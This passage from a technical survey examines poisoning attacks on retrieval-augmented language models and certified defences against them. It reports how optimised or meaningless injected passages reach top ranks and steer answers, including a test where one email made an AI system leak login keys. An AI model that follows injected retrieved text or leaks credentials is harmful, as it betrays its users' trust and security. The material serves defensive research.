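Even without text added to raise their similarity to the question, the passages in the first column took between a third and nearly all of the places. When the passages included text written for an unknown retriever, the language model PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 91–99% of the questions. These passages took at least 89% of the places with each of the three retrievers that Zou and colleagues tried, probably because any competent retriever ranks a passage highly when it closely matches the question.

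### Can a few passages reach the top for many queries?

A passage written for one known question has an easy task. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, studied a harder one, in which a few passages have to appear for questions that the attacker has never seen. With full access to the retriever, they grouped similar training queries and optimised one 50-token passage for each group. They counted an attack as successful if at least one injected passage reached the top 20 for a held-out query:

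| Retriever | Natural Questions, 1 passage | Natural Questions, 10 passages | Natural Questions, 50 passages | MS MARCO, 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 34.9% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 16.3% |
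| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 11.6% |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the Natural Questions test queries for every retriever. The passages also worked in other subject areas. Fifty passages optimised for Contriever on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the queries in a financial collection. The passages had no effect on BM25.

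The attack by Zhong and colleagues hardly needs an original document, so a limit on the distance from one would not address it. The result could be regarded as an edit, since each passage starts as a random passage from the collection, but 5,000 replacement steps on 50 tokens can leave little of the original. Starting from 50 mask symbols instead lowered the success rate on Contriever with ten passages only from 98.1% to 95.8%.

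Newer retrievers, many of them built on large language models, resist this attack much better. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, repeated the test in April 2026 on eight retrievers, again with full access and 50-token passages. The table shows top-20 success rates with 50 injected passages, averaged over five runs:

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
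|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever and BGE-M3 are the two older designs. Li and colleagues link Contriever's weakness to its dot-product scoring, which lets a passage raise its similarity score by having an unusually long vector. Larger models also seem harder to attack. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11.0% for the largest. Nobody knows why GTE did so well, because its developers haven't published its training details. When Li and colleagues tested passages optimised for one retriever on another, the success rate stayed below 1% for every pair.

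These figures come from one search method, so other attacks might do better, even against GTE. A different attack in *TROPT* (2026) put an injected passage in the top ten for 72–76% of held-out queries from a targeted set. It worked on the open model E5 and on an OpenAI embedding model available only through a paid API.

### How high can a passage written for one query score?

A top-K certificate depends mainly on the highest score that any single passage could get for one query. Attacks on many queries at once give little evidence of this maximum, because each passage has to compromise between the queries.

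In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) optimised one added text for each target query, with instructions for the language model that reads the results. Without optimisation, such texts were never retrieved on any of 11 benchmarks, presumably because they had little to do with the question. With a short optimised opening, they were retrieved nearly 100% of the time across eight embedding models, including commercial ones. The attacker could not see the collection and needed only the vectors that the embedding service returns. The attack cost as little as $0.21 per target query on OpenAI's models.

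An added passage can rank highly even if it is meaningless. In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) optimised strings of mostly punctuation and odd letter combinations, none of which contained a word from the query, and tested them on five retrievers and seven collections, with 256 queries each. The strings scored higher on average than the query's best relevant passage in 32 of the 35 combinations of retriever and collection, and their median rank was 1 in 28 of the 35. Random strings almost never succeeded.

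Results for the smallest Qwen3 model show how the two kinds of test differ. In Li and colleagues' experiment, fifty passages shared across queries reached the top 20 for 25.1% of HotpotQA queries. In Gupta's, strings made for individual queries outscored the best relevant passage for 42% to 95% of queries, depending on the collection.

For the queries on which Gupta's meaningless strings outscored the best relevant passage, a certificate that no such text can do so would be false. His collections had at most 57,600 documents, and the strings might rank lower in a larger one, but whether they outscore the relevant passage doesn't depend on collection size. The result does depend on the retriever's design. ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate vector for each token and matches them individually, gave the relevant passage the higher average score on five of the seven collections.

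### Would limits on new passages help?

A defender could narrow $X$ by accepting only text that meets some rule. The rule is useful only if it admits most good passages and the defender can still bound the highest score in the narrowed set.

A length limit can produce a real certificate, because a short passage is close to the empty text. The following bound is a derivation from randomized deletion, not a published result. Suppose the smoothed ranker deletes each word with probability $p$ and gives an empty copy a score of 0. An $m$-word passage is the empty text with $m$ insertions, so by the insertion bound its smoothed score is at most

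$$1-p^m.$$

With 90% deletion, the ceiling on a new passage's smoothed score is 0.77 for 14 words, 0.79 for 15 and 0.998 for 58. If the document at rank 3 has a smoothed score of 0.78, no new passage of up to 14 words can enter the top three, even if it is a correct one-line answer.

Without such smoothing, limiting passage length offers little protection. When Zhong and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned Contriever with 50 passages, their success rate was 63.5% with 10-token passages and about 80% with passages of 20, 50 or 100 tokens.

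Limiting the vocabulary to dictionary words would exclude Gupta's strings but not the false passages in PoisonedRAG, which are ordinary prose. Banning the query's own words would also remove many legitimate answers.

Filtering by fluency has the same weakness. Simple defences are possible against Zhong and colleagues' passages because they look unnatural. Zou and colleagues' passages look more natural, and a perplexity threshold that caught most of them also flagged a large share of the clean texts. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes passages that are meaningless but still hard to detect by perplexity. The attack also gives them different wording from a top-ranked document but a similar embedding, so a search for near-copies would miss them too. A fluency rule would not by itself yield a certificate, because someone would still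 have to bound the ranker's score over all fluent texts.

Chang and colleagues prove that finding an opening guaranteed to get a text into the top K is NP-hard when the attacker can't see the collection, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This result doesn't protect ordinary cases, as their own success rate shows.

Limits on the source are different because they use information that the text doesn't contain. If only approved publishers can enter the top K, an outsider's passage stays out however well it scores, and the agency's new page can still get in. But good pages from unknown authors stay out too. Yin and colleagues point out that many collections come from the open web or from users, where approving every source is impractical. An email inbox accepts text from strangers by design, and in one of Chang and colleagues' tests a single email made an AI system leak login keys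 in over 80% of trials. Approved sources can also contain bad text. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

### How far can new passages push existing documents down?

A defender who can't bound the score of a new passage can still bound the damage by counting. With fixed pointwise scores, a document's rank is one more than the number of documents that score higher. Adding $n$ passages raises that number by at most $n$, so

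$$\text{new rank}\le\text{old rank}+n.$$

If n passages are added and the system returns K + n results instead of K, the results still include all the original top K. For K = 5 and two new passages, the fifth document can fall no lower than seventh, so seven results are enough. This displacement bound holds for any ranker with fixed pointwise scores and any attack, and it needs no smoothing or sampling. It can't be improved without further assumptions, because all n passages may take the top places.

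Suppose the attacker also edits $m$ documents below rank K. Without an edit certificate, those documents might also overtake documents in the top K, and the system would need K + n + m results. With a valid certificate, edits within the limit can't lift any of them past the document at rank K, so K + n results are enough even if the attacker edits every lower document.

The defender has to know $n$, the number of added passages (not pages), or at least an upper limit on it. A new page of 1,129 words adds 12 passages if the system splits pages into 100-word passages. The system would have to return 505 results to protect five against the 500 passages in Zhong and colleagues' largest attack.

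### When does the count fail?

The bound assumes that adding a passage leaves all the other scores unchanged. BM25 doesn't quite satisfy this, because new passages can make a rare word more common and so reduce its weight. Take a collection of 1,000 equally long passages about eggs, and a query that contains the words "boiled" and "storage". One passage contains "boiled" and five others contain "storage". A common version of the formula gives these weights:

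| | Weight of "boiled" | Weight of "storage" |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 6.50 | 5.20 |
| After adding five passages that use "boiled" twice | 5.04 | 5.21 |

Adding five passages moves the original "boiled" passage from first place to eleventh, behind the five new passages and the five "storage" passages. Such shifts are much smaller in a collection of millions, and the defender can prevent them by computing the weights from a fixed, trusted copy of the collection.

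Two-stage search also needs a larger candidate list. If BM25 supplies 100 candidates and the passage that the reranker would rank first is the hundredth, one new passage can push it off the list before reranking. When $n$ passages are added, fetching $100 + n$ candidates prevents this, provided the first-stage scores of existing passages stay fixed. The reranker then receives the original 100 and exactly $n$ others, so each original can fall by at most $n$ places.

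The bound on the final order does not hold for rerankers that read several passages together. A reranker designed to avoid repetition might demote the food-safety advice because a new copy has almost the same content. The count still guarantees that the original candidates reach such a reranker if it accepts enough candidates, but it does not guarantee their final positions.

New passages can also make approximate search miss an original document altogether. Large systems usually find similar vectors with an index that examines only part of the collection, and adding passages can change which part it examines. Gupta used exact search, as did Li and colleagues, so their attack rates might be different with an approximate index.

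The displacement bound guarantees only that the original passages remain in the results. For each question, Zou and colleagues added five false texts and retrieved 50, so at least the original top 45 remained. On HotpotQA, the attack still produced the attacker's answer for 41% of questions when the retriever was unknown and 43% when it was known, down from 99% and 94% when only five texts were retrieved. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a single added text per question can be enough to manipulate the answer. Retrieving one extra result would then keep every original passage, but the language model would still receive the false one.

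## What can be guaranteed if only the number of added passages is limited?

Keeping the original passages in the results doesn't protect the answer, so several defences certify the answer, or a summary of the passages behind it, instead of a document's rank. They assume only that at most $b$ of the $K$ retrieved passages are malicious, and those passages can contain any text.

### Answering from each passage separately

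*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence of this kind. An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a single bad passage can influence everything the model writes. RobustRAG has the model answer the question separately for each passage, seeing only that passage, so a bad passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

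The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the system returns the answer with the most votes. Injected passages push existing ones down by at most one place each, so the top $K-b$ good passages are certain to stay in the results. Let $v(a)$ be the number of these passages that lead the model to answer $a$, and let $a^*$ be the answer with the most votes. If

$$v(a^*)-\max_{a\ne a^*}v(a)>b,$$

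the system returns $a^*$ whatever the attacker writes. The other $b$ passages can give a rival at most $b$ more votes, which isn't enough to catch up, and they can't take votes away from $a^*$.

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about how long boiled eggs keep, and the model answers from each passage separately. In rank order, its answers are one week, one week, two weeks, one week, no answer, one week, one week, no answer, two weeks, and one week.

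| Bad passages allowed | Good passages sure to remain | Votes for one week | Votes for two weeks | Lead | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 2 | top 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | top 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | top 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | no |

With four bad passages, the attacker could make "two weeks" win by five votes to four.

This test needs the clean list, which a running system doesn't have because some of the passages it retrieves may already be bad. Xiang and colleagues use the test to evaluate a defence on a dataset, where they have the correct answers. Their certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly under any allowed attack. It therefore measures correctness as well as stability, unlike the certified robust query rate (CRQ) for rankings.

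The same argument implies that a running system that uses voting could still get a certificate from the list it sees. Replacing one bad passage with the good one it pushed out can take a vote from the leader and give one to a rival, so it changes the lead by at most two. If the observed lead exceeds $2b$, the clean list would have given the same answer. In the egg example, all ten answers together give "one week" a lead of four, which is enough for one bad passage but not for two. The certificate shows that the attack didn't change the answer, but the answer could still be false.

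### Combining answers in free text

Voting fails when the model writes free-form answers, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" would count as different answers. Xiang and colleagues propose two alternatives.

Keyword aggregation extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. If $n$ passages produced an answer, it keeps the keywords whose count is at least

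$$\min(\alpha n,\beta),$$

where the designer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The model then answers the question again from an alphabetical list of these keywords, without seeing the passages.

To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues group the keywords from the good passages by count. Keywords with counts at or above the threshold always survive, and those with counts more than $b$ below it never do. The attacker decides which of the rest survive, so the procedure runs the model on every combination of them and checks that every answer is correct. If more than 15 keywords are in doubt, there are too many combinations to check, and the question counts as uncertified.

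Suppose seven good passages each give an answer to the egg question and one bad passage adds another. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=3$, the threshold is 1.6. "Week" and "refrigerator" appear in several good answers, so they stay in the list. "Shell" and "freezer" appear once each, so the attacker can choose whether to keep each one, which gives four possible lists to check. A new word such as "six" appears only in the bad answer, so its count is 1, below the threshold, and it is removed.

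The printed procedure can be unsound when few passages produce an answer. If only four good passages produce one, the bad answer brings the total to five and the threshold falls to 1. The word "six" then survives, but the procedure builds its lists only from words in the good answers, so it never checks a list containing "six". The procedure is sound only if the threshold is higher than the number of bad answers.

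This could affect many questions. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found in *ReliabilityRAG* that on average only 26% of the passages retrieved for the same RealtimeQA questions contained the correct answer word for word. For Natural Questions the figure was 31%. Other passages may still produce an answer, and RobustRAG's program may treat such questions as failures, so some keyword certificates are in doubt but not necessarily wrong. Xiang and colleagues also report the same certified accuracies twice, once with $\alpha$ as 0.2 and once with 0.3. With 0.3, the gap arises only when two or fewer good passages produce an answer.

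Decoding aggregation combines the answers as the model writes them. At each step, for each passage, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the system adds these up across passages. If the token with the highest total leads the second-highest by more than a threshold $\eta$, the system writes that token. Otherwise it writes the token the model would choose without any passages.

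Each bad passage can change the lead by at most 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. With one bad passage and $\eta=4$, a lead above 5 among the good passages guarantees that the output is the best token, and a lead of 3 or less guarantees that it is the token the model predicts without passages. For leads between these limits, the attacker can choose which of the two appears, so the certification follows both branches and collects every possible text. With $\eta=0$, which Xiang and colleagues use for short answers, the attacker can introduce a new token if the lead is 1 or less, and certification fails.

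### How much does RobustRAG certify?

Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question with Google Search and allowed one bad passage. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about the news. They also asked for 50 short biographies, which another language model scored from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B. "No retrieval" means the model answered from memory.

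| Task and method | Mistral: no retrieval | Mistral: clean | Mistral: certified | Llama: no retrieval | Llama: clean | Llama: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, voting | 9 | 81 | 71 | 21 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 8 | 71 | 38 | 2 | 64 | 34 |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 8 | 62 | 37 | 2 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 30 | 61 | 26 | 10 | 56 | 31 |
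| Natural Questions, decoding | 30 | 62 | 29 | 10 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies, keywords | 59.4 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 19.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Biographies, decoding with $\eta=4$ | 59.4 | 63.4 | 51.2 | 19.6 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

Clean accuracy is close to that of an undefended system. Without the defense, Llama scored 79% on multiple choice, 61% on RealtimeQA and 57% on Natural Questions. Certified accuracy is high for multiple choice and roughly half as high for free text. With 100 questions, a rate of 38% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

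Bad passages can't affect a model that reads no passages, so the no-retrieval figures are a useful comparison. On Natural Questions, Mistral answers 30% of the questions correctly without retrieval, which is at least as many as RobustRAG certifies. Mistral's biographies also score at least as high without retrieval as the score RobustRAG certifies. In these cases RobustRAG improves clean accuracy but not the worst case. On RealtimeQA, where the questions are about news too recent to be in the model's training data, nearly all of the certified accuracy depends on retrieval.

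In a second biography setting, with $\eta=1$, the attacker could sometimes produce more than 1,000 different texts. In some of these cases, Xiang and colleagues scored only 100 of them. Those 100 may not include the lowest-scoring text, so the resulting scores are estimates and may be too high. The table doesn't include them.

The guarantee weakens if the attacker can add more passages or replace existing ones. In multiple choice, certified accuracy for Mistral stays above 50% with three bad passages out of ten but reaches zero with five. If the attacker can replace any one passage instead of adding one, certified accuracy falls from 71% to 59%, because replacing a good passage can remove a vote for the right answer. For free-text answers on Natural Questions, the same change lowers certified accuracy from 26% to 20% with the keyword method and from 29% to 13% with the decoding method.

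RobustRAG takes 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, far less than the thousandfold increase in ranker evaluations for CertDR. Each of RobustRAG's ten prompts is short, and it needs no random copies.

### Removing passages that contradict the majority

Shen and colleagues object that keywords discard too much of what the passages contain, especially in long answers. Their defence, ReliabilityRAG, uses the separate answers only to select passages and then gives the full text of the selected passages to the model.

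The model first answers from each passage separately, and the system drops passages that yield "I don't know". A second model, trained to judge whether two statements contradict each other, compares every pair of answers. The system then builds a graph with one point per passage and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other, and looks for the largest set of passages with no lines between them (a maximum independent set). If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, passages 1, 2 and 3 are consistent with each other, and so are 1, 2 and 5, so the system chooses 1, 2 and 3.

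If the contradiction model never makes a mistake, the guarantee is easy to prove. The good passages all agree, so they form a set without lines. Every bad passage contradicts every good one, so a set without lines can't contain both. As long as fewer than half of the passages are bad, the largest set without lines is exactly the good passages.

The main theorem allows mistakes. Let $g=K-b$ be the number of good passages. The contradiction model wrongly separates two good answers with probability at most $\epsilon_1$, and misses a contradiction between a good and a bad answer with probability at most $\epsilon_2$. The theorem requires

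$$b\le\frac K5,\qquad \epsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{g},\qquad \epsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)g-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,g},$$

for some $\mu$ between 0 and ½ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, where $e\approx2.718$. The chance of selecting any bad passage then shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows.

These conditions are demanding. With ten passages, two of them bad, and $\mu=\tfrac14$, the model can wrongly separate at most about 3% of good pairs and miss at most 23% of real contradictions. With 20 passages, four of them bad, the first limit falls to 1.6%. Shen and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 91% for their contradiction model on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These accuracies are not the two error rates in the theorem, so they don't show that the theorem applies.

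Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees little for short lists. One step of the proof bounds the chance that too many good passages contradict each other by

$$e^{-\mu(g-1)/6}.$$

For eight good passages and $\mu=\tfrac14$, this term is 0.75, so the proof allows a failure rate of at least 75%. Reducing the term to 5% takes about 90 passages, but the algorithm checks every possible subset, which Shen and colleagues consider practical only up to about 20 passages.

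They also simulated short lists with $\epsilon_1=0.05$ and $\epsilon_2$ of 0.2 or 0.4. The chance of selecting a bad passage stayed near zero with up to about three bad passages in a list of ten, or seven in a list of 20. None of these settings satisfies the theorem's conditions, so the simulations are better evidence for short lists than the theorem is.

Both the proof and the simulations assume that the contradiction model's errors are independent. This is hard to justify when an attacker writes the text. Good answers to the same question tend to be alike, so a bad answer that the model classifies as consistent with one will probably be classified as consistent with all of them. The egg-box seller could write that boiled eggs keep for a week and stay freshest in the seller's box. That contradicts none of the good answers, so the advertisement stays in the selected set. Shen and colleagues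 reply that a targeted attack has to change the answer and must therefore disagree with the good passages. This is plausible for a false fact but less so for an added recommendation.

The figures below are not certified, because the experiments tested particular attacks. One of ten passages, at either rank 1 or rank 10, contained an instruction to give the attacker's answer. Natural Questions figures are percentages of correct answers, and biographies are scored out of 100.

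| Model and defence | Questions, clean | Bad passage at rank 1 | At rank 10 | Biographies, clean | Bad passage at rank 1 | At rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 56.2 | 40.0 | 13.6 | 72.9 | 65.5 | 11.5 |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG keywords | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 58.6 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 60.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 73.5 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
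| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG scores higher than RobustRAG in every column, most clearly on biographies, where keywords lose the most information. But RobustRAG can certify some of its answers, whereas ReliabilityRAG's theorem covers only the choice of passages and depends on error rates that nobody has measured under attack.

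For lists of 50 passages, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs, choosing higher-ranked passages more often, and apply the same selection to the answers from these pairs. In their worked example, bad passages have 10% of the total weight, so the probability that a pair contains no bad passages is $0.9^2=0.81$. The probability that more than half of the 20 pairs contain no bad passages is at least 97.9%.

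That is enough only if the selection step tolerates bad text in up to half of the pairs, which Shen and colleagues prove only for a contradiction model that makes no mistakes. Their theorem for an imperfect model tolerates bad text in up to a fifth of the pairs. With a fifth instead of a half, the same formula guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 99.6%.

The weighting also makes the top rank more valuable to an attacker. In the experiments, each passage has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so the first has about 10% of the total and the last about 0.06%. On RealtimeQA, a bad passage at rank 50 made Mistral give the attacker's answer about 1% of the time, compared with about 22% at rank 1.

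### A majority of subsets

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids having the model generate many separate answers. The method forms every subset of $n$ passages from the $K$ retrieved and represents each subset by the embeddings of its passages, joined end to end into one vector. The distance between two subsets is the angle between their vectors. For each subset, the method finds the smallest ball centred on it that contains more than half of all the subsets, then selects the subset whose ball is smallest. The language model receives a weighted average of the embeddings in that subset.

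The argument requires more than half of the subsets to be free of bad passages:

$$\binom{K-b}{n}>\frac12\binom Kn.$$

With $K=10$ and $n=2$ there are 45 subsets. Two bad passages taint 17 of them and leave 28 clean, so the condition holds. Three taint 24 and leave 21, so it fails. Larger subsets tolerate fewer bad passages:

| Passages per subset | Subsets of 10 | Clean with 1 bad passage | With 2 | With 3 | Most bad passages allowed |
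|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 36 | 28 | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 84 | 56 | 35 | 1 |
| 4 | 210 | 126 | 70 | 35 | 1 |

A clean majority does not guarantee that the selected subset is clean. With two poisoned passages and $n=2$, the ball holds at least 23 subsets, up to 17 of which may be tainted, including the one at its centre. Counting alone guarantees only that the ball contains six clean subsets. Tan and colleagues say they don't assume that clean and poisoned passages are separate in the embedding space, but they later rely on a separability assumption to link the centre to the clean subsets.

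Tan and colleagues certify a limit on how far the selected vector can turn. If a ball of radius $R$ around the original choice would still hold a majority of subsets after any allowed attack, then the new choice also has a ball, of radius at most $R$, that holds a majority. Two majorities of the same collection must share a member, and both centres lie within $R$ of it, so the two choices are at most $2R$ apart. Finding the best centre exactly takes too long, so they use an approximation, with a limit of $3R$.

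For 45 subsets and two bad passages, $R$ is large because the ball must contain at least 40 subsets at the start for 23 to remain after the attacker changes 17. The average certified limit in attacked tests ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or 48 to 134 degrees. Even the smallest of these is more than half a right angle, which allows a large change in meaning.

The theorem also does not cover the language model's answer. Two passages that differ only in saying "one week" or "six weeks" may have almost the same embedding but lead to different answers. Certifying the answer would require proving that the model gives the same answer for every vector within the limit. The limit also applies to the joined vector of the selected subset, while the model receives a weighted average of that vector's parts.

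The main experiments used $K=8$ and $n=3$, which gives 56 subsets. One bad passage leaves 35 subsets clean, but two leave only 20, too few to meet the condition. Tan and colleagues describe 20% of the retrieved passages as poisoned, which would be 1.6 out of eight. With two bad passages, the ball would have to contain 65 subsets, more than the 56 that exist, so the reported limits make sense only for one bad passage.

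The method did well as an empirical defence. Across six language models, three datasets and four attacks, the attacker's answer appeared at most 9% of the time. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, one of the attacks from PoisonedRAG cut an undefended system's accuracy from 61% to 26%. Under the same attack, Tan and colleagues' method had 62% accuracy and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time, while RobustRAG had 66% accuracy and gave it 9% of the time. Tan and colleagues' method took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. These results cover only the tested attacks, and the angle limit doesn't explain why those attacks failed.

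### A guarantee for the list itself

The closest published guarantee for a ranked list comes from recommender systems, which use people's ratings to recommend items such as films. An attacker can create fake users whose ratings distort other users' recommendations. In *PORE* (2023), Jia, Liu and colleagues prove that if the system recommends $N$ items to a user without an attack, at least $r$ of them remain under any attack with a given number of fake users. They compute $r$ separately for each user.

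PORE trains an ordinary recommender on many random samples of the users and recommends the items that come up most often across the samples. A simplified version of the argument resembles the proof for randomized deletion. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a sample contains no fake user, and let $p_i$ be the share of clean samples that recommend item $i$ to the user. After the attack, item $i$ comes up in at least a share $\rho p_i$ of the samples, and any other item $j$ in at most $\rho p_j+1-\rho$. Item $i$ therefore stays ahead of $j$ if

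$$p_i-p_j>\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

With samples of 100 from 1,000 real users, one fake user gives $\rho\approx0.90$ and a required lead of 0.11, while five give $\rho\approx0.59$ and a required lead of 0.69.

For search with fixed pointwise scores, the displacement bound already gives a guarantee of this form, with $r=K-b$. PORE needs sampling because one fake user can change the scores of every item. Unlike a fake user, an added passage can take a place in the results, so a search version of PORE could never guarantee that more than $K-b$ of the original results remain. It might still help with rerankers that process several passages together, for which the displacement bound does not hold, but no such version seems to have been published.

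### Where does the limit on bad passages come from?

RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG all take $b$ as given. With fixed pointwise scores, the number of bad passages in the top $K$ is at most the sum of three counts:

- passages that the attacker adds;
- documents already in the top $K$ that the attacker controls;
- documents below rank $K$ that the attacker edits.

A valid edit certificate only rules out edited lower-ranked pages entering the top results, and only for edits within its limit. Suppose an attacker adds one passage, owns one of the top ten and edits thirty lower-ranked pages. A certified ranker would reduce the maximum number of bad passages in the top ten from ten to two, and RobustRAG could then certify some answers. But CertDR certified only 9.5% of passage queries at K = 10, so for most queries the edited pages could not be ruled out.

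An edit certificate does not limit the number of added passages. Zou and colleagues added five false texts for each question. If all five enter the top ten, half of the retrieved passages are bad and RobustRAG certifies nothing. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for defences in the retrieval stage that would reduce the number of bad passages reaching RobustRAG.

Shen and colleagues argue that reaching the top of a web search is difficult because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades. That may be a reasonable assumption for a large search engine, which uses signals such as links and a site's reputation. It is much less reasonable for a dense retriever that compares only embeddings, since attacks have put even meaningless strings at rank 1. If an attacker's passage ranks first, ReliabilityRAG would favour it when two sets are equally large.

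A defender could set the limit by rule, for example by allowing each publisher only one passage in the top $K$. The top $K$ would then contain at most one bad passage for each publisher the attacker controls, however many pages each publisher adds. This guarantee relies on an assumption about identity instead of one about text, so it fails if the attacker can cheaply register new publishers.

Retrieving more passages also helps if the attacker can add only a fixed number. Five false passages make up half of the top ten but only a tenth of the top 50. However, this helps only if the extra passages contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues found that retrieving more than ten brought smaller improvements because lower-ranked passages add less relevant information.

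### Does each good passage have to be enough on its own?

Pathmanathan and colleagues, who proposed the fragment-voting defence RAGPart, object that methods like RobustRAG need each good passage to contain enough information to answer the question on its own. But some questions need several passages. For example, a system may have to combine two passages to find out whether the director of one film is older than the director of another.

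Passages that produce no answer don't vote, so the requirement is weaker than the objection suggests. Voting works if the good passages give the right answer a lead of more than $b$. In the egg example, two of the ten passages gave no answer and the certificate still covered three bad passages. But Shen and colleagues' figures suggest that a large enough lead can be hard to get. If 26% of ten passages contain the answer, that is two or three passages, enough to outvote one bad passage and sometimes two.

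In a later version of their paper, Xiang and colleagues give the model passages in small groups. On RealtimeQA, groups of three removed the seven-point loss in clean accuracy that Mistral had with decoding aggregation. However, ten passages form only four groups, and one injected passage corrupts its whole group. It also moves the passages below it into different groups, so the certification has to check every position where the injected passage might appear.

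Grouping does not help if only one pair of passages contains the answer. At most one group can include both passages, so the right answer gets at most one vote, and it needs a lead of more than one. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and certifying each. For the two films, the system would look up each director's age separately, and both answers would have to be certified. If 70% of the simpler questions have a certificate, the share of question pairs with both certified could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

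ReliabilityRAG gives the selected passages to the model together, so the final answer can combine them. This works well for biographies, where each passage contributes different facts and few of them conflict. But if a passage is useful only in combination with another, the model answers "I don't know" when it reads that passage alone, and the system discards the passage before selection begins. PRA-RAG does not require the model to answer from each passage alone, but it does not certify any answers.

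A defence that relies only on the text and on a limit on the number of bad passages cannot guarantee the true answer when one good passage contradicts one bad passage and no other passage helps. Suppose the good passage says that boiled eggs keep for a week and the bad one says six weeks. A defence that allows for one bad passage must also work in the opposite case, where the six-week passage is the good one. No rule can return the true answer in both cases, because the text is the same in both. The defender needs either more good passages that agree or some other reason to trust one of them, such as its source.
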